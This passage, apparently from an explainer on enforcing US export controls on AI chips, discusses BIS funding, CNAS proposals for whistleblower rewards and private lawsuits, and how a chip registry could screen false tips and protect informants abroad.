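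The Trump administration requested $313 million for BIS in fiscal 2026 and $450 million in fiscal 2027. The 2027 request is more than double the 2025 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think it would not give BIS all the resources it needs. It is unclear how much Congress will provide. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and Congress was still discussing a stopgap budget in early December. Stopgap budgets usually keep agencies close to the previous year's spending, so BIS could have to prepare for the Chip Security Act before it gets any large increase.

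CNAS argues that more enforcement would pay for itself through fines. It estimates that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement. But BIS may be unable to collect that money from companies abroad. Fines also generally go to the US Treasury, so BIS would still depend on Congress to fund its staff even after a year of large fines.

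### Paying people to report smuggling

An owner can falsify its ledger and leave missing chips unreported, but it usually needs people to pack the servers, drive them away and keep the replicas out of sight. Any of these people could tell BIS, and the Singapore case shows that one anonymous tip can be enough to start an investigation.

CNAS proposes that Congress pay whistleblowers for such information, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for tips about securities fraud. It credits the SEC programme with helping to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to create a similar programme for exports in April 2025.

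The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If BIS used the same scale and collected the maximum $240 million fine for the Malaysian order, a technician who reported it could receive at least $24 million. That would be a strong incentive to report, even for someone the smugglers had paid well to keep quiet.

But if the reward is a share of the fine, the technician might risk a career to expose a shell company and receive nothing because the company has no money. BIS could avoid this by paying rewards from a common fund, or by offering a fixed sum for each recovered chip. At $2,000 a chip, a tip that led to the recovery of all 2,400 would earn $4.8 million, or 4 per cent of what the chips cost.

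CNAS also suggests letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as the US False Claims Act allows in cases of fraud against the government. This might work well against a large American seller that ignored clear signs of diversion. It would be much less useful against a dissolved company in Penang, since a private citizen would have even more trouble than BIS finding its records and assets.

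Rewards would also attract false tips, some from competitors, and a registry would help BIS identify them. If a warehouse worker sent a photograph of a serial number in Shenzhen, BIS could look up the chip's owner, seller and approved site within minutes. If the chip had used its keys to sign a response to a landmark server in Singapore that morning, someone had probably copied the label, and BIS could ask the worker for better evidence before sending anyone to investigate.

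Informants abroad would also need to stay anonymous, because Congress can bar American companies from firing them but cannot protect a Malaysian technician from a local employer or a worker in Shenzhen from the Chinese police. BIS would need a secure way to receive tips, staff who could read them in Chinese and Malay, and a way to pay the reward without revealing who earned it.
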